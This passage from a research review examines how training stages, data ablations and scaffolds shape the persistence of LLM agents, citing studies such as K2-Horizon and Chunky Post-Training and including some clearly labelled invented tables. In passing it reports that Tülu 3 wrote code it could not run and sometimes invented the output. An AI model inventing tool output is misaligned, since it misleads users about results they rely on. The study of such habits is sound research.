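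Oh and colleagues turned thinking off in the post-trained models that supported it, to make the families more comparable, while Mehta and colleagues used maximum reasoning effort before and after training. A model with thinking on may consider three ways around a failure and reject two before it acts, so its log shows one change of approach, whereas a model without thinking might have tried all three. Turning thinking off makes the logs easier to compare, but it may also test the post-trained model in a condition that its training didn't prepare it for.

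### What changes from one stage to the next

A difference between two checkpoints shows that something in the training stage between them mattered, but not what. The problem is worst when developers don't disclose how they trained their models. Oh and colleagues acknowledge this for their 14 pairs and use the term "reinforcement learning" loosely, since the finished models had also been through other kinds of training. In a separate experiment, they knew exactly what had changed because they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct themselves, on two small puzzle games, to test a new way of sampling attempts during training. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, ordinary reinforcement learning raised success on one attempt from 20.7% to 46.5% but lowered success within 128 attempts from 76.6% to 55.0%.

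Even when the training recipe is public, consecutive stages often differ in both data and objective. K2-Horizon's last stage used supervised fine-tuning instead of rewards and was also the first to include Terminus 2 episodes. Either change could have removed the loops, but the data is the more likely cause because of how often the agent waits in those episodes. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* avoids this confound by training the supervised and reinforcement-learning versions on matched data. Isolating the effects of particular data requires changing the training set while keeping the objective fixed.

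The order of training stages also matters. Tülu 3 goes through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, while K2-Horizon did the reverse. The drop in loops during K2-Horizon's fine-tuning is therefore the effect of fine-tuning a model already trained with reinforcement learning. The 32B model in the K2-Horizon family went straight from mid-training to fine-tuning. Running its two checkpoints on the same tasks would show whether loops also disappear without earlier reinforcement learning, though the model also differs in size and length of training.

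Comparing checkpoints from a single training stage avoids some of these difficulties because the objective stays the same. Liu and colleagues used a series of such checkpoints to track source-action persistence, the tendency to keep an old action after the task changes. A steady trend over many checkpoints is better evidence than one difference between endpoints, but it still comes from a single run. Naboulsi argues more generally that to prove a reward produced a behavior, researchers have to change the reward during training and see whether the behavior changes.

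### Handing one checkpoint's failure to another

Different checkpoints also fail at different points. A more capable model gets past the easy obstacles, so the failures in its log come from harder ones, where giving up may be more reasonable.

*Reach or Solve?* (2026) hands episodes from one released checkpoint to another to find out which ability is behind the gains from reinforcement learning. To compare persistence without differences in the starting situation, researchers could let each checkpoint continue from the same saved failure. They would have to run the continuations, because predictions from separate logs can be wrong. Gonuguntla, cited in *Reach or Solve?*, switched models partway through live episodes and found that each model's own past runs predicted the outcome poorly.

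The checkpoint that takes over inherits a history written by another model, which may affect it as much as the failure does. Researchers can measure this by collecting failures from both checkpoints and having both continue from each. Suppose the results for two checkpoints were as follows:

| Share that repeats the failed action (invented figures) | Base checkpoint continues | Trained checkpoint continues |
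|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint wrote the history | 60% | 25% |
| Trained checkpoint wrote the history | 50% | 15% |

Replacing the base checkpoint with the trained one lowers repetition by 35 points whichever history the agent receives, so most of the difference comes from the weights. Changing the history lowers it by 10 points, but that figure also includes the effect of any difference between the two sets of failures.

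Researchers could run this kind of test with K2-Horizon's public checkpoints. They could save a state in which the mid-trained model has already interrupted a stalled terminal four times, then have the released model continue from there. If the released model waits, its training is strong enough to override the pattern in its context. If it sends a fifth interrupt, it may almost never loop in its own runs only because it rarely starts a loop.

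## Changing the training data

Comparing checkpoints can link a habit to a stage of training, but not to particular examples. Suppose fine-tuning on recorded episodes makes an agent retry failed downloads more often. The cause might be episodes in which other agents retried, or an incidental feature the episodes share. To find out, researchers have to retrain the model on different examples.

### Copies that differ in one kind of example

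Researchers start with several copies of the same weights and train them with the same objective and settings, changing only one kind of example. They can remove those examples, alter them, or mix them in at several proportions. Let $\theta(D, r)$ be the weights after training on dataset $D$ with random seed $r$, and let $D'$ be the changed dataset. If $P$ is the share of runs in which the agent persists after a setback in scaffold $s$, the estimated effect of the change over $R$ seeds is

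$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{data}}(s) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bigl[P(\theta(D', r), s) - P(\theta(D, r), s)\bigr]$$

Removing examples also shrinks the dataset, so the model either trains for fewer steps or sees the remaining examples more often. Replacing the removed examples with unrelated ones of the same length avoids this problem.

Several seeds are necessary because two training runs on identical data can produce models that differ in persistence. If persistence varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the standard error of the difference between two datasets is $4\sqrt{2} = 5.7$ points with one run per dataset and 3.3 with three. Testing the same trained models on more tasks can't reduce this error.

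*Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026) reports how many tests a coding agent ran per episode in three training configurations. Between the first and second pass through the tasks, the average fell by 45%, 44% and 57%. The largest fall came with a scaffold that included checking tools and reminders. A single run per configuration is little evidence about the cause, which the researchers don't claim to know.

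*SWE-Trail* (2026) trained each copy of a 124-billion-parameter model on one of two sets of recorded coding episodes, with three training runs per set, then tested the copies on new software issues. The copies trained on the set with shorter episodes and less rereading of files also took fewer actions and reread files less. The share of runs with a check after the last edit differed by only about one point on either benchmark. The data therefore seems to have affected one kind of repetition, but rereading a file doesn't always follow a setback and is often sensible after an edit. The sets differed in more than one way, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

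### Every repository in the same directory

*K2-Horizon* describes a habit that a model learned because of an oversight in its training data. The mid-training data included 2.3 million recorded episodes of an agent attempting coding tasks based on real changes to GitHub projects. The researchers varied the difficulty, wording and amount of guidance, but every project was in a directory called `/workspace`. In later tests on projects stored elsewhere, the model kept looking for `/workspace`. Tasks that didn't state the directory took twice as many commands, and the pass rate fell by 40%.

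Whether this agent kept returning to `/workspace` or also tried other places, its extra work came at least partly from a false expectation about where the project was. Someone who saw only the logs might think the agent was unusually determined.

From the fourth stage of mid-training, the researchers used episodes in which the directory varied and added a turn in which the agent checks where it is. Their account of the fix gives no measurement of the model's behavior afterward. Because the change was not a controlled comparison, even if the searches stopped, the cause could have been the varied directories, the added turn or something else in the fourth stage.

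A controlled version would train four copies from the checkpoint before that stage:

| Directory in the training episodes | Without the inserted turn | With the inserted turn |
|---|---|---|
| Always `/workspace` | Original data | Tests the turn alone |
| Varied | Tests the variation alone | The researchers' fix |

Researchers would test each copy on the same tasks, varying whether the project is in `/workspace` and whether the agent is told the directory. They would record how often the agent looked in `/workspace` again after failing to find the project there. The published checkpoints and data pipelines should make this feasible, especially with the smaller models in the family.

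To test why the largest model stopped getting into interrupt loops, researchers could similarly repeat its last stage of fine-tuning without the examples of waiting for a stalled terminal. During reinforcement learning, the agents also lost reward for repeating tool calls, which may be why exact repetition nearly disappeared at that stage. A data ablation couldn't test that explanation. Researchers would need to remove the penalty and keep the tasks the same.

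### Habits from a few hundred examples

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled ablations of this kind on single answers. It examines how models learn accidental patterns from the separate datasets that developers combine for fine-tuning. Tülu 3's data, for instance, includes about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to challenge a user's mistaken assumptions. About 250 of them ask when someone invented something they didn't, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The finished model also rejected true claims in the same format, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

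To test whether those 250 examples were the cause, Murray and colleagues trained models with different numbers of them. They also varied how many examples gave a normal answer about a real invention. Using fewer rejections or more normal answers reduced the false denials, and the models still rejected over 90% of the false claims. Removing the whole collection of examples that challenge the user also reduced false denials. The effect of the 250 examples therefore depended on the rest of the training data.

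Altering examples can give a cleaner test than removing them. Tülu 3 often ends its answers to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that appears in more than 100,000 of its training examples. Murray and colleagues deleted the phrase from some examples and trained models on different mixtures of the edited and unedited versions. The models used the phrase more often when a larger share of their examples contained it. A model that never saw it in fine-tuning never used it, which rules out pretraining as the source.

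They followed several such habits through later stages by measuring how much a trigger in the prompt changed the model's behavior:

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{behavior} \mid \text{trigger}) - P(\text{behavior} \mid \text{no trigger})$$

Preference optimization and reinforcement learning strengthened some habits and weakened others, but generally didn't remove them. The researchers found no simple way to predict which would happen. Tülu 3, for example, had learned to write code that used a Python mathematics library, although it couldn't run the code and sometimes invented the output. Adding mathematical typesetting commands to a question made this habit 50% more common and lowered accuracy. The habit persisted after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even though that training rewarded correct answers.

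The evidence about causes is stronger for fine-tuning than for the later stages, because the ablations didn't include reinforcement learning. The account of those stages comes from comparing checkpoints.

None of this measures persistence, since the models gave single answers and met no setbacks. A habit that is strong on the first turn might also weaken as an agent's history grows. When Murray and colleagues put earlier exchanges in the context, the false denials became less common, even when those exchanges showed the model rejecting other claims.

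### The same data at different stages

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combined data mixtures with different sequences of training stages. It measured which of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, a model agreed with on survey questions. This doesn't measure persistence either, but the design would suit an experiment that does.

They built 11 training sets in which the share of examples matching the first group's opinions, $p$, ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. They then trained three base models along five paths:

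- supervised fine-tuning alone
- fine-tuning, then preference optimization
- fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning
- fine-tuning, preference optimization, then reinforcement learning
- fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, then preference optimization.

In the main experiment, every stage before the last used a balanced dataset, so the models usually entered the last stage with no strong preference. Differences between mixtures could then come only from the data in the last stage.

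If a model's answers match the first group's $n_1$ times and the second group's $n_2$ times, its agreement score is $A = n_1/(n_1+n_2)$. Let $p$ be the first group's share of the training answers. Training amplifies an imbalance if $A$ and $p$ are on the same side of one half and $A$ is further from it. For example, a model trained on 70% first-group answers that gives them 90% of the time has amplified the imbalance by 20 points.

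All five paths amplified imbalances on questions the training had covered. The amplification was weakest when preference optimization came before reinforcement learning, and remained strong when the order was reversed. The effect of a training set can therefore depend on the order of the training stages as well as on the set's contents.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether more training could remove a preference. They took 11 fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%, and varied the share of Democratic examples in the last stage of training. A second round of supervised fine-tuning restored balance in every version when 40% to 60% of the new data was Democratic. Preference optimization on balanced data left the models close to where they started, and strongly partisan models needed a clear majority of opposing examples to reach balance. When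 the training sequence included reinforcement learning, some models didn't reach balance with any mixture.

Researchers could adapt this design by letting $p$ be the share of training episodes in which an agent keeps working after a failed action instead of reporting the failure and stopping. They would hold constant how often the continuing agents repeat an action or switch to another, or vary that in a separate experiment. The results on opinions suggest that persistence could rise faster than the share of persistent examples, and that balanced data might not bring it back down, but the same pattern may not hold for persistence.

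An ablation that deletes every retry from a persistent model's recorded episodes might still leave some of that model's influence behind. Liu and colleagues found that smaller models picked up a larger model's opinions by learning from its responses, even when the training data contained no explicit opinion questions.

### Training on recoveries and long episodes

The most direct test would compare a model's persistence after training with and without examples of recovery from failure. In FC-SWE, the model made better use of failures on a second attempt if it had been trained on failures, but the scaffold always controlled whether it retried. An experiment on willingness to continue would have to leave that choice to the model.

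*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) comes closer to measuring how long an agent works. The researchers trained versions of a terminal agent on recorded episodes with different length limits. The version with a 16K limit produced 21 successful runs of at least 20 turns, spread over 12 tasks, compared with 11 runs over six tasks for the version with an 8K limit. The researchers explain that short episodes rarely show the sustained trial and adjustment that these tasks need.

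That explanation is plausible, but the evidence that persistence increased is limited. If the 32 long successes were independent and equally likely to come from either version, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time. The count also leaves out failed runs, where persistence matters most, so the 16K version may have worked for longer or may only have succeeded more often in its long runs.

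Researchers also need to know which training examples contain a recovery from a mistake. *Investigating the Role of Instruction Variety and Task Difficulty in Robotic Manipulation* (2024) found that some program-generated demonstrations for training robots used more moves than others for the same task. The paper suggests that a robot model may learn to correct mistakes from these longer demonstrations. However, the researchers didn't train a model without them, and a demonstration with extra moves doesn't necessarily contain a mistake.

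*K2-Horizon* offers a more precise definition. Its data filter normally rejects episodes with invalid tool calls, but has a recovery setting for some sources. That setting accepts an invalid call if four conditions hold:

- The environment returned an error.
- The agent didn't simply repeat the failing call.
- There were at most three errors in a row.
- The last turn with tool calls succeeded.

Researchers could compare a copy trained with this setting to one trained without it. They would have to match the tasks, because episodes with errors probably come from harder tasks. The setting also favors agents that switch rather than repeat, so the comparison couldn't show the effect of training on sensible retries.

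### Training a model to reproduce its scaffold

Recorded episodes reflect both the model and its scaffold. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, asked whether a model can learn to do what its scaffold does. They ran a model in a scaffold and trained a student model on a record of everything it produced. They then tested the student's accuracy without the scaffold, but did not measure its persistence.

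In one experiment, Qwen3-1.7B solved competition mathematics problems in a tree-shaped scaffold. The model wrote 64 separate solutions, then combined them in groups of four until one remained, which took $64 + 16 + 4 + 1 = 85$ calls. This raised accuracy from about 31% for a single attempt to 43.6%. Student models of the same size, which had to write the whole process in one response, leveled off near 36%. They recovered most of the gain from small trees but did badly with the deepest ones.

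Changing how the same-size students trained made little difference. A 4-billion-parameter student beat the smaller model with its scaffold, although it may have been better at mathematics even before training on the records. In experiments on simpler puzzles, students the size of the original model also fell short across different amounts of data, training lengths and seeds, while larger students narrowed the gap and sometimes closed it.

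Gai and colleagues also prove that some scaffolds can solve problems that a limited student can't. Suppose the task is to decide whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of $N$ points with one-way links. The scaffold keeps a list of the points it has reached and asks the model at most $N^2$ easy questions, each only about whether a link exists between two given points. The student has to solve the whole problem from a description of the network.

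Under standard assumptions, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only what a class of shallow circuits called $\mathsf{TC}^0$ can compute. A short stretch of written reasoning doesn't change this. If the student may write $c\log_2 n$ symbols for an input of length $n$, choosing from an alphabet $\Sigma$, the number of possible texts is

$$|\Sigma|^{c\log_2 n} = n^{c\log_2|\Sigma|}$$

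This number grows only as a power of $n$, so a shallow circuit can check every text in parallel. But finding paths is among the hardest problems in a class called $\mathsf{NL}$, which most complexity theorists believe $\mathsf{TC}^0$ doesn't contain. If they are right, no such student can answer correctly for every network.

The proof doesn't cover long reasoning, and a working agent can write thousands of tokens and read its own history. Deciding to retry a command also seems much simpler than searching a network. The simplest scaffold that Gai and colleagues tested is more relevant. A small model wrote strings of matching brackets, and whenever a checker found a mistake, the scaffold deleted the last four tokens and let the model continue. The student learned to go back by writing a marker.

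| Version | Valid strings, usual bracket frequencies | Valid strings, reversed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Original model alone | 94.7% | 65.0% |
| Original model with scaffold and perfect checker | 99.6% | 87.3% |
| Student that decides when to go back | 97.0% | 67.7% |

The student recovered about half of the scaffold's benefit on familiar strings and about an eighth on the others, although a quarter of its training records came from the reversed frequencies. After training, its weights determined when to go back, but the student still needed a small scaffold to delete the four tokens each time the marker appeared.

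### When the record leaves out the request to continue

Developers can move persistence from scaffold to model in the same way, perhaps without intending to. The *K2-Horizon* researchers generated long research conversations for training and set a target length for each one. If the model stalled while writing a conversation, their software sent it a short request to continue. They later deleted these requests because they weren't real user messages. The software also rejected repeated searches and told the model why, so the record shows the agent trying something else.

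If an agent stopped before finishing a coding session, the software resumed it, up to three times. In another set of coding tasks, a second model with access to the correct solution reviewed the work each time the agent tried to finish. If the work was flawed, the software discarded that attempt, gave the agent a hint and withheld the tool for ending the task. For models that supported it, the hint appeared as the opening of the agent's own reasoning. The record therefore shows the agent reconsidering and continuing to work, with no sign that the software had kept it from ending the task.

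The researchers used this review on tasks the agent had failed alone, and the share of tasks with at least one success rose from 54.1% to 73.0%. A second attempt without any review would probably have produced some of that increase, but the effect on the agent's records doesn't depend on that figure.

*RSI-Prime* (2026) collected its training data in a similar way, from agents that train other models. A controller resumed runs that had ended early, and the researchers recorded its interventions separately from the agent's actions. They kept only runs in which the model the agent was training improved substantially. A model that learns from those runs would mostly get examples of persistence succeeding, because many of the runs in which persistence achieved nothing were left out.

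Whether such data makes a model more persistent is a question for a controlled experiment. Researchers could record episodes on the same tasks with and without requests to continue, delete the requests, and train copies of one model on each set. They would match the total amount of training text, since the requests make episodes longer. An invented set of results shows why they should then test both copies in both scaffolds:

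| Share of runs that continue after a setback (invented figures) | Tested without re-prompts | Tested with re-prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on episodes recorded without requests | 30% | 70% |
| Trained on episodes recorded with requests, then deleted | 65% | 75% |

Re-prompts add 10 points for the copy trained on edited records and 40 for the other. Someone who tested only the copy trained on edited records would conclude that its persistence came mainly from the model. That would be correct for the agent as it now runs, but the habit began with a scaffold that can't be found by inspecting the agent.
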